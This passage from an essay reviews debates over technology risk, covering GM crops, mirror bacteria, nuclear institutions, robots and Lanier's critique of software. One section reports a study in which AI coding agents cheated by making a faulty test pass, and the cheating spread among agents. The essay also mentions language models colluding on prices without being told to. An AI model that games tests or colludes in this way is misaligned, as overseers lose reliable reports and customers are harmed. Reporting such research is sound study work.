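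The total area does not show which crops never reached the market. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* describes a study in which the economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman and the plant scientist Alan Bennett traced 558 innovations in product quality, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. They found that the flow of innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined. Zilberman linked the drop to Europe's halt on approvals that year and its influence on regulators in other countries. Crops that resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller had reached the market fairly quickly. But only five of roughly 560 quality traits ever reached farmers, according to de Grazia, Rada and Graff in *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*.

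An industry council paid for part of the study, and a coincidence of dates does not prove causation. Most research projects fail anyway, so five out of 560 is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have succeeded under looser rules. If Zilberman was right, regulators held back products that shoppers might have liked, while the pest-control crops they were mainly worried about went on to cover millions of hectares.

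Europe has also slowed GM crops less than a ban on planting suggests. Farmers in most EU countries still cannot grow them, with Spain and Portugal as the exceptions. But many governments that restrict planting allow imports, and de Grazia and colleagues found that 74 percent of all approvals worldwide between 1992 and 2024 were for importing GM crops as food or animal feed.

The EU is now loosening its rules for some plants bred with newer techniques. In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that the existing GM law also covered plants bred with new mutagenesis techniques, which change a plant's own genes. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. It will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

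The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains how the law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These plants are exempt from the GM law, although seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties. All other plants are in category 2. They still need risk assessments, authorisation and full labelling, and each country may forbid their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

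A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. In 2001, according to James's figures, practically every hectare of the world's GM crops had one or both of those traits. The EU has therefore accepted a new kind of modified plant while keeping its restrictions on the kind that Europeans objected to 25 years ago. This is probably the best case for the sociotechnical view, because nobody could have predicted where the EU would draw the line by studying gene editing alone.

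### Prophecies that prevent themselves

A good warning may look foolish afterwards if institutions can respond to it. Brown and Duguid called such warnings "self-unfulfilling prophecies". Their examples were Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply, and H. G. Wells, who expected a century later that technology would crush a society unable to keep up with it. They argued that both men, by warning of these outcomes, helped to prevent them.

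They told a different story about Malthus in the chapter. There, society escaped the fate he predicted through more productive farming and the move to cities, where people wanted smaller families. Neither change was a response to Malthus. His warning did harm by providing a justification for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. In this version, Malthus is an example of how exaggerated threats lead to harmful responses, and Oppenheimer, who had warned about nuclear weapons, becomes the prophet whose warning helped. Brown and Duguid feared that alarm about new technologies could similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury.

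Their change of mind about Malthus shows a problem with the whole idea. When a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have prevented it, it may have gone away for unrelated reasons, or there may never have been any danger. Brown and Duguid offered no way to tell these apart. They mentioned the Y2K computer bug as a problem that planning had prevented. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little broke. But little broke in Italy or South Korea either, where people had done much less, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others had fixed.

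The ozone layer is a clearer case because each step from the warning to the outcome can be traced. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage it. Scientists later measured the damage, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the concentration of the main gases in the air then began to fall.

A long list of failed doom forecasts is therefore less reassuring than it seems. People can reasonably dismiss the eleventh forecast if the first ten were baseless, but if those ten failed because frightened people worked hard to prevent them, dismissing the eleventh would make it come true. The list could also never include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Brown and Duguid understood at least part of this, and wrote that society cannot ignore such prophecies just because earlier ones proved wrong.

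Brown and Duguid's own examples, however, include Langer's household reactor and the power stations that utilities never built, which were forecasts of plenty that nobody had any reason to prevent. The failure of these forecasts is good evidence that people forecast technology badly, but it is little evidence of whether people cope with dangers in time.

### How long new institutions take

Joy had hoped that scientists of good conscience would refuse dangerous work. Brown and Duguid thought this was a weak response to such a large threat, and typical of a digital culture that admired individuals and despised organisations. They wanted people to put as much energy into building radically new institutions as they had put into the technology. They admitted that institutions are often slow, but delay can be useful when speed is part of the problem, at least where no rival is ready to press ahead.

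Their main precedent was the Progressive Era in the United States, which they took from the political scientist Robert Putnam's book *Bowling Alone*. In the late nineteenth century, Americans acquired telephones and electric power while millions moved into crowded, corrupt and unhealthy cities. Americans responded by founding organisations and passing laws. The chapter's examples include the Red Cross, the American Federation of Labor, the Sierra Club, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the first antitrust laws.

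The chapter puts this burst of invention in the early years of the twentieth century, but it was spread over a much longer period. The American Bar Association, also on the list, dates from 1878, the Red Cross from 1881, the Federation of Labor from 1886 and the Sierra Club from 1892. The NAACP followed in 1909 and the ACLU in 1920. These dates span 42 years, longer than the 30 years Joy allowed for the arrival of intelligent robots. Even after an institution exists, it can take a long time to act. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in 1890, and the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil 21 years later. Most of these organisations dealt with the effects of industrial life on people, and few tried to restrain a technology.

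The atomic age is a closer precedent. Brown and Duguid borrowed the economist Michael Damian's idea that nuclear power had been a "social laboratory" in which societies had to deal with risk, waste and weapons all at once. They named the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the results. But Congress had set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to build weapons and develop nuclear power as well as to control both. Under the commission, the American stockpile grew to more than 31,000 warheads in the 1960s. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because critics doubted that one agency could both promote an industry and regulate it.

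An institution can speed a technology up as easily as slow it down. Brown and Duguid knew this, and pointed out that universities, laboratories and government agencies had produced modern science. They did not say what would make a new institution slow a technology down, or give a design for the institutions they wanted.

### Industries, armies and small groups

While American utilities were cancelling reactors, governments kept building nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the number of countries with nuclear weapons rose from five in 1964 to nine in 2006. Lenders, customers and protesters could stop a utility from building reactors, but they had much less influence over the military.

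Institutions also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The real number stayed far lower, partly because of a treaty against their spread, inspections, and alliances that reduced countries' need for their own bombs. But inspectors could count physical material, since nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium. Joy had warned that GNR would need nothing so rare. Even the nuclear controls were imperfect. In a note, Brown and Duguid mentioned that a Scottish nuclear plant could not account for nearly 375 pounds of uranium and that another 250 pounds were missing in Lithuania.

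The constraints that slowed GM crops are even less suited to stopping a small group. StarLink was a disaster for Aventis because the company had a reputation, customers and a great deal of money to lose. A terrorist cell has no customers and does not apply for approval. Brown and Duguid addressed this problem only briefly, in a note about Kaczynski. They wrote that people who cut themselves off from social networks can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". That was true of Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs. But Joy argued that new technology would let the next such person do far more damage, and Brown and Duguid do not answer that argument in the note.

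Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money, laboratories and trained scientists, offers some support to each side. In the early 1990s its members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. They failed because they could not produce an effective weapon (their anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines). The authorities did not find out about these attempts until later. The sect then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and the police closed its laboratories only after that attack. For years the public had been protected by technical difficulty rather than by institutions, and Joy expected that difficulty to shrink.

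Slowing a dangerous technology also achieves less when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and that good institutions cut this to 0.5 percent. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) to about 39 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). That is a large reduction, but few people would accept the remaining risk. How bad one failure could be depends on whether an engineered organism or machine could keep copying itself after it escaped, and Brown and Duguid had separate reasons for doubting that it could.

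## Brown and Duguid on self-replication and robots

Joy feared self-replication because a replicator, once released, can keep copying itself without people. Brown and Duguid answered that nothing copies itself without help from its surroundings. Every organism or machine needs materials, energy and tolerable conditions, and people who cannot control the replicator may still be able to control those. A replicator can also destroy what it depends on. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of them, much as a nuclear reaction far above the critical point blows its fuel apart. If the hosts are human, the survivors can organise against the virus.

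### Malthus and the limits to growth

Their historical example was Malthus, whose *Essay on the Principle of Population* appeared in 1798. Malthus reasoned that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows by only a fixed amount in the same time. Over two centuries, or eight doublings, population would grow 256-fold and food only ninefold. The world's population actually grew about sixfold between 1798 and 2000, and food production kept up.

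Brown and Duguid were a little unfair to Malthus when they blamed tunnel vision. He never expected the population to grow 256-fold, because he thought hunger and poverty would stop the growth long before that. Their own note quotes him on necessity "acting as a check". So Malthus already believed that the environment limits replication. His mistakes were to think that farmers could raise the limit only slowly and that people would have as many children as they could feed. If the second were true, as Brown and Duguid observed, rich countries would have the largest families.

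The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who knew Malthus's work, put the idea of a limit into an equation in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of replicators, r is their growth rate when nothing is scarce, and K is the largest number the environment can support. When N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket approaches 0 and growth stops. If people cut K below N, the bracket turns negative and the population shrinks.

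Brown and Duguid answered Joy's worry, which was mostly about the growth rate r, with an argument about the carrying capacity K. Starting from one replicator, a population takes about log₂K doublings to reach half of K. This is about 30 doublings if K is a billion and 60 if K is a billion billion, so a population that ends up a billion times larger takes only twice as long to grow. Rapid copying is therefore fairly harmless if K is small, but if K is enormous, people get very little extra time to respond.

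In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler calculated how fast replicators would multiply if nothing limited them. If each copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one replicator would become about 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler recognized the limit, adding that they would run out of chemicals long before then. But the gray goo in the passage Joy quoted was "omnivorous", and for a machine that can feed on almost anything, K is most of the biosphere.

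Merkle, who also wanted to build such machines, thought K would be close to zero outside the laboratory. Brown and Duguid quoted his remark that artificial replicators "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". He said it was hard enough to design one that worked there, let alone one with the adaptability that living things had evolved. This is a good reason to doubt that gray goo would arise by accident. It is much less reassuring about engineered organisms, which start with that adaptability.

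The Malthus example also complicates the case of robots, because people escaped the limit by being clever enough to raise the carrying capacity, K, and intelligent robots might do the same.

### Seaweed and computer viruses

Brown and Duguid's example from nature was *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading off the coasts of France and California. It had found a suitable niche without predators, and the native seaweeds it was smothering could not organise against it.

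People could control the seaweed's environment, and doing so worked when they started early. In 1984 the seaweed covered about a square metre of the Mediterranean seabed below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 it had spread over thousands of hectares. That June, divers found it in a lagoon north of San Diego. They soon began covering the patches with tarpaulins and pumping chlorine underneath, and in 2006, after spending about $7 million, officials declared it eradicated.

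Public health works in a similar way. Handwashing, rules against spitting and the reporting of infectious diseases make society less hospitable to germs. Computer users can go further by disconnecting or switching off. Brown and Duguid pointed out that the "I love you" virus of 2000 spread by tempting people to open a message, and that the network it travelled on also carried the cure. Later outbreaks fit their account fairly well. The WannaCry worm infected some 200,000 computers in May 2017, mostly ones missing a security update, and it largely stopped spreading when a researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running. But computer networks are an unusually easy case because people built the whole environment.

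Brown and Duguid admitted that controlling a natural environment is harder. DDT killed malarial mosquitoes but did long-term damage to other species, and doctors struggle to poison a tumour without poisoning the patient. Their rule that a virus must not be too efficient also has exceptions, because it works best for a germ that depends on one host. The chytrid fungus, which biologists blame for the loss of dozens of amphibian species, can wipe out one kind of frog and survive in species that tolerate it.

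### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, may be a stronger counterexample. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning by 38 scientists in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked in effect how large K would be for such a bacterium. It would not necessarily starve for lack of food with the right handedness, because some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. The scientists found enough of these nutrients in a wide range of natural environments, including the bodies of animals. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the ability to digest ordinary glucose.

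The usual checks on bacteria might also be weak. The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many predators might be unable to digest them, and immune systems might barely respond to them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Merkle's reassurance does not apply to mirror bacteria, since they would be as robust as the natural strain their makers copied.

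Designers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, which is almost exactly the control Brown and Duguid had in mind. The scientists thought this safeguard would be unsafe, because the bacterium might evolve to live without the nutrient, and another laboratory could fairly easily remove the dependence. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some places but not the whole biosphere. In the equation, nobody can lower K across the world's soil and sea, so the only safe value of N is zero.

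These predictions concern an organism that does not exist. Mirror bacteria would be worse than natural ones at using many nutrients, and Adamala and colleagues called their own analysis uncertain. Still, most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had worked toward mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

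Researchers then restrained themselves. In a 2025 article for Think Global Health, some of the same scientists wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The scientists who wrote the article also thought self-restraint would not be enough.

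Governments have moved more slowly. The United States Government (2026) issued a policy on 20 July that ends federal funding for some kinds of dangerous biology. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, lists mirror life among these kinds but notes that no government has banned the research by law and that scientists are divided. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* says the policy covers only federally supported work for now, though officials will consider rules for private research. Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

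Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" opposes creating mirror life. Holding back has required little sacrifice so far, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the technology ten to 30 years away, so the agreement has not yet been tested by anyone who both wants to build a mirror bacterium and is able to.

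The case supports Joy as well as his critics. Scientists gave up a line of research because of where it might lead, which is what Joy meant by relinquishment. They acted through a journal, meetings and funders, the kind of institutions Brown and Duguid thought would work better than individual refusals. The environmental argument also still holds in a narrower form, because the first mirror bacterium would depend on a laboratory. Adamala and colleagues proposed preventing anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and monitoring sales of the building blocks.

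### Bots, robots and a poll

Brown and Duguid doubted that robots would ever get out of control. They began with bots, programs that search, communicate and negotiate for people on the internet. Bots were good at gathering and sorting data, which people do badly, but poor at tasks that need judgement, taste or initiative. Brown and Duguid therefore saw them as complements to people and expected improvements to make them better bots rather than more human.

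Brown and Duguid argued that robots with bodies had the same weaknesses and a harder task. These robots had an "inability to learn in any significant way", so they would lack common sense for a long time. Computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. Robots' most serious handicap was that they had no social existence, since people learn to speak, think and judge by living among other people.

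Brown and Duguid had "graver doubts" that, even if robots did become intelligent, it would be only a "small step" from one robot to a robot species, as Joy claimed. Part of Joy's reasoning seemed to rest on an article about peptides, short chains of amino acids, that could copy themselves. The article's author was unsure whether the discovery was important or a mere curiosity.

Brown and Duguid also cited a poll from Humanoids 2000, a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that September. Experts rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" from zero to five, and their collective rating was zero. An average of exactly zero would require every expert to choose zero, so the figure was probably rounded or a median. Brown and Duguid did not say how many people voted.

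"Eventually" also sets no date, so zero is a very strong answer. The robots of the time were certainly weak, and one roboticist admitted in MIT News that they could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board. But that is little evidence of what robots might do in a century.

A zero also does not necessarily mean that people will stay in charge as they are. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the conference's opening talk, according to MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future*. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) wrote that robots would never take over from people because people would merge with machines first. An expert who believed this could answer zero and still agree with much of what Kurzweil predicted.

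Experts no longer answer so confidently. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer to one question was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The two results come from different questions and different respondents, so they do not precisely measure a change of opinion.

### Learning, language and common sense

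The claim about learning was too strong even in 2000. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans, mostly by playing against itself. But nobody had yet built a machine that could learn a wide range of skills.

Language models provided one. Their developers train them to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and from this the models learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, which is better than a five-year-old would do.

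Programs made similar progress on common sense. Researchers had long tested it with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a program must work out what "it" refers to. Grammar allows either answer, so the program needs everyday knowledge about fitting things into suitcases. By 2019 a language model was getting about 90 percent of such questions right.

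Brown and Duguid had concluded that a machine would have to live among others to gain common sense, but language models gained a great deal of it from text alone. They could reply that people with a social existence wrote that text, so the common sense still came from society. That is true, and it is a better explanation of why language models work than many engineers would have given in 2000.

The idea that bots would do different work from people has not held up either. Writing software takes judgement and tacit understanding, yet Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites earlier research finding that computer and mathematical work accounted for 37.2 percent of conversations with one widely used AI assistant by 2025. A program can still complement the person using it, even when it does work that another person used to do.

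### From a debate to a cartel

Brown and Duguid listed things that artificial life would have to do before it could threaten society, including entering a debate, taking a class, passing a law and engineering a cartel. In the chapter they added "among themselves", which made the test harder because robots would need the beginnings of a society to hold their own debate, not just the social skills to join a human one.

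Machines can now do several of these things, at least in miniature:

- **Enter a debate.** In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people online. When it had some personal information about its opponents, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two differed. Models also debate among themselves. Yilun Du and colleagues (2023) had copies of one model read and criticise each other's answers, which raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77 to 85 percent.
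- **Take a class.** Beatriz Borges and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions from 50 university courses, and it answered about two-thirds correctly. This is closer to sitting an exam than to taking a class, since the model learned nothing lasting from the questions.
- **Pass a law.** In a 2024 experiment called Project Sid, the company Altera put AI agents in the video game *Minecraft* under a written constitution with a tax. The agents voted on amendments and then changed how much they paid. People had written the original constitution and designed the voting procedure.
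- **Engineer a cartel.** Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the models to collude and they could not talk to each other, but they soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how far above. Lawyers would hesitate to call this a cartel because the models made no agreement, though customers would have paid more all the same.

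People built the setting for each of these experiments and could shut it down. The experiments show that machines can take part in social activities, but they don't show machines running a society.

### How cheating spread among AI agents

Vaid tested whether AI agents influence each other's behavior in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. An agent is one working session of a model, and most sessions used the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

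Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated, mostly because a sentence in the team instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

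Seeing a teammate succeed had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. This may be partly because the cheat showed them how to do it. But the label also mattered. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the same code from 96 to 68 percent. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated.

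Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent. Cheating was in a sense a replicator, and it depended on its environment much as Brown and Duguid would have expected.

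The agents' bad habits did not last long, and the agents passed them on far less reliably than human groups pass habits on to new members. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

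Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results do not show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

### Where a group gets its power

Vaid's agents were social enough to follow a bad example and to warn each other about it, but they had almost no organisation. They could not change the rules, expel a cheat or delete an entry from the record. The person who wrote one sentence about how acceptance worked had more power over the group than any agent in it. Vaid mentions another 2026 study, by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported cheating to their group but lacked the tools to stop it spreading.

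This fits the part of Brown and Duguid's argument that applies even to clever machines. People owe much of their power to laws, firms and armies, which let them act together and keep doing so after individual members leave. A million clever machines without anything similar may be less dangerous than we would expect from their number. But Brown and Duguid said machines would be no threat "at least until" they managed the things on the list, so their argument becomes less reassuring as machines manage more of them.

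The list also leaves out an easier route, in which people let machines use existing institutions. A company can give an AI system a budget and authority over staff, and the system can then act through the company's organisation. Kaczynski's scenario of gradual dependence worked in roughly this way. Brown and Duguid came closest to the problem when they asked who would be legally responsible if an autonomous bot caused harm, but they expected any such incidents to be minor.

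## Lanier's argument from brittle software

Jaron Lanier doubted that people could build the dangerous machines that Brown and Duguid expected society to restrain, partly because of his own failures with software. He moved to Silicon Valley in the early 1980s to program computer games. According to The Sun, an American literary magazine, he invented VPL Research on the spot in 1984 because *Scientific American* would not feature a scientist who didn't belong to an institution. VPL became a virtual reality company, and its software often crashed. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Cave writes that Lanier spent much of his twenties trying to write software that would not break so easily, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as his mentor. "I ultimately didn't pull it off," Lanier told Cave.

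The online forum Edge published Lanier's 9,000-word essay "One Half a Manifesto" in September 2000. *Wired*, which had printed Joy's warning in April, ran it in December, according to the Los Angeles Times piece *Jaron Lanier*. Lanier called it half a manifesto because a whole one would also have described the computer culture he loved.

### Six beliefs

Lanier's target was a set of beliefs that he called cybernetic totalism. He took "cybernetic" from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had compared steering a ship to the feedback in a device such as a thermostat. Lanier admired the comparison and objected only to people who treated it as the explanation of everything. He listed six of their beliefs:

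1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is unimportant.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution is the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, life and matter will become as changeable as software is supposed to be, and computers will overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

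The date in the sixth belief is ten years earlier than Joy's.

A forecast of doom depends little on the first four beliefs. A robot could displace people whether or not it had experiences, and someone could accept all four beliefs and still think that nobody will manage to write the robot's software. Lanier wondered whether the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose ideas he saw behind the movement, also accepted the sixth belief and, if not, what flaw they had found in it. He himself suggested that the forecasters had confused ideal computers with real ones, and he asked readers to judge that point apart from his views on the first five beliefs. But that point is his reason for rejecting the fifth belief, so the two cannot be entirely separated, and it is more useful to divide the first four beliefs from the last two.

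Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay for The American Prospect, thought this reading missed the best part, Lanier's warning against any theory that claims to explain everything. He complained that other readers had preferred to haggle over practical matters, but whether robots will displace anyone by 2030 is a practical matter.

### Why large programs break

Lanier accepted the hardware forecast and thought it reasonable to wonder what a computer a million times faster than his own could do. But before computers can design better computers, someone has to write the software that starts the process, and Lanier saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could write it. The enthusiasts therefore had to assume that software would either improve along with hardware or evolve by itself.

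Holland had attacked the first assumption at Stanford in April, and Lanier attacked it at greater length. He had hated the Unix operating system in the 1970s, and was dismayed that investors in 2000 were counting on Linux, which he considered Unix under a new name. He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved and that programmers had learned to run larger databases and networks. This admission weakens his argument somewhat, because a robot needs to understand speech much more than it needs a good operating system.

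Lanier thought the main trouble with software was that it is brittle and "breaks before it bends". Years later, in his magazine column *Jaron's World*, he contrasted programs with DNA. A small change in DNA usually makes a small change in the animal, which is why gradual evolution can work, but flipping a single bit in a program might crash it. Programmers who change a line of code to see what happens therefore learn little from the result.

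Brittle software is more likely to fail as it gets larger. Suppose a program works only if every part is right, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. With 10,000 parts, the program has a 99 percent chance of working. With a million parts the chance is 37 percent, and with ten million it is about 1 in 22,000.

Real programs are less brittle than this. According to a Microsoft memo that leaked in February 2000, Windows 2000 had more than 63,000 potential defects, yet many businesses used it for years. Most faults in a large program do only minor damage or are in code that rarely runs, though it is hard to tell in advance which fault will break the program.

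Large programs also contain a lot of old code. *The Central Metaphor of Everything?* (Lanier, 2001) uses the computer file as an example. Until the early 1980s, computer scientists still argued about whether files were a good idea, and the first, unreleased version of the Macintosh did without them. But Unix, the released Macintosh and Microsoft's systems all had files. Files then became fixed by the same process that gave typists QWERTY, because too many programs depended on them for anyone to remove them. Lecturers taught students about files as if they were a fact of nature, like photons.

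Lanier thought designers' ideas could get stuck in the same way. Lewis (2018), in *Phenotropic Programming?*, retells an example in which two teams, one simulating a heart and the other a lung, agree on exactly which messages their programs will exchange. Once other people rely on that agreement, neither team can easily change it, even if biologists discover that the organs interact in some other way. Lanier called this "sedimentation".

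Programmers add to the mess because they are in a hurry. Planning ahead to make a later programmer's job easier takes time and money, and faster processors push companies to release new versions quickly. Lanier suspected the same would happen even if something other than people wrote the code.

Legacy code explains a good deal about why Windows was unpleasant to use in 2000, but it is a weaker reason to think that nobody can write an intelligent program. Lock-in comes from having millions of users who depend on old choices. A laboratory building its first robot has no such users and could replace any code that got in the way.

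Lanier has a better argument in *The Central Metaphor*. He came to think that Moore's law applies to things with simple interfaces to their surroundings and fails for things with complicated ones. A chip's designers know exactly what signals will go in and what should come out, so they can keep improving it without worrying much about the outside world. A robot that works among people has one of the most complicated interfaces possible.

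### A hundred times more data

Lanier's main example of software falling behind was an indexing program, which reads all the files on a computer in advance so it can search them quickly later. Around 1990, indexing his laptop took about an hour. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop with a far bigger disk, and indexing took all night.

Part of the reason is mathematical, since the work a program does often grows faster than the amount of data. At one doubling every 18 months, processors become about 100 times faster in ten years. Suppose the data also grows 100-fold, from a million items to 100 million, and that each of three tasks took an hour on the old machine:

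| Task | Work for n items | Increase in work | Time on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every item once | n | 100 times | 1 hour |
| Sort the items | n log n | 133 times | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Compare every item with every other | n² | 10,000 times | 100 hours |

The work of sorting grows by a factor of 100 × log(100,000,000) / log(1,000,000), or about 133. The work of comparing every pair grows much more. To keep that task down to an hour, the processor would have to become 10,000 times faster, which takes 20 years of Moore's law for every ten years of data growth.

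But building an index is mostly reading and sorting, so the mathematics accounts for only about 20 minutes of Lanier's lost night. He also mentioned that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and this bottleneck explains more of the delay. If a disk holds 100 times as much and the computer can read from it only ten times as fast, a full read that used to take one hour would take ten.

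That is a hardware problem, and the slow program was still doing 100 times as much work as the old one. Spotlight, which Apple introduced in 2005, eventually removed most of the nuisance by indexing the disk once and then updating the index whenever a file changed.

The example also assumes that the data keeps growing. If it stays the same size, even comparing every pair is 100 times faster on the new machine. A robot with human abilities would presumably need a very large program, but not one that keeps doubling in size every 18 months. The mathematics of overhead therefore gives little reason to think hardware could never catch up. Lanier's doubt that anyone could write such a large program is a more serious objection.

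### Fast layers and slow evolution

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to avoid writing the software. They imagined running a neural network on top of an ordinary system such as Linux. Moore's law would let the network grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system beneath it.

Lanier answered that both software and nature are built in layers, and that in every known example a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Programmers in 2000 could write small programs for web pages quickly, but they all looked alike. Germs can become resistant to a new drug within years, but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He thought this trade-off between the speed and extent of change might be unavoidable.

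Human culture looks like a counterexample. People's genes have changed only slightly in the past 10,000 years, while their knowledge and behavior have changed enormously. Children can learn algebra with the same kind of neurons their ancestors used for hunting. Similarly, a neural network might learn many new skills without any change to Linux, the operating system it runs on.

The other hope was that programs would evolve by random variation and selection. Lanier enjoyed working on this, but more than a decade of research had produced only isolated successes and had not improved software in general. He described evolution as brilliant at optimising and stupid at strategy. It improves a design in small steps, each of which has to work, so it gets stuck when every route to a better design passes through a worse one. As evidence, he pointed out that no animal had ever evolved wheels.

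Bacteria come close, since many of them swim by spinning a filament with a rotary motor and have done so for billions of years. More importantly, Lanier accepted that evolution had produced people, and people write software. So his objection is about speed, but a computer can run through generations much faster than nature can. Koza had at least tried to estimate how much computing that would take.

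### Three kinds of nanobot

Lanier applied his argument to the scenario in which nanobots take over, and thought there were three likely outcomes:

- Nanobots are everywhere, but they run old software such as Linux.
- Nanobots evolve, but no faster than living things, so they do little for millions of years.
- Nanobots soon do new things, but they depend on people.

In all three cases, he concluded, "humans will be in control, for better or for worse."

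That doesn't follow for the first two, because a replicator can do a lot of harm with poor software. In November 1988, a design error in a computer worm slowed thousands of computers to a halt. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written the worm to spread quietly across the internet, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself onto machines that already had it, and the copies piled up.

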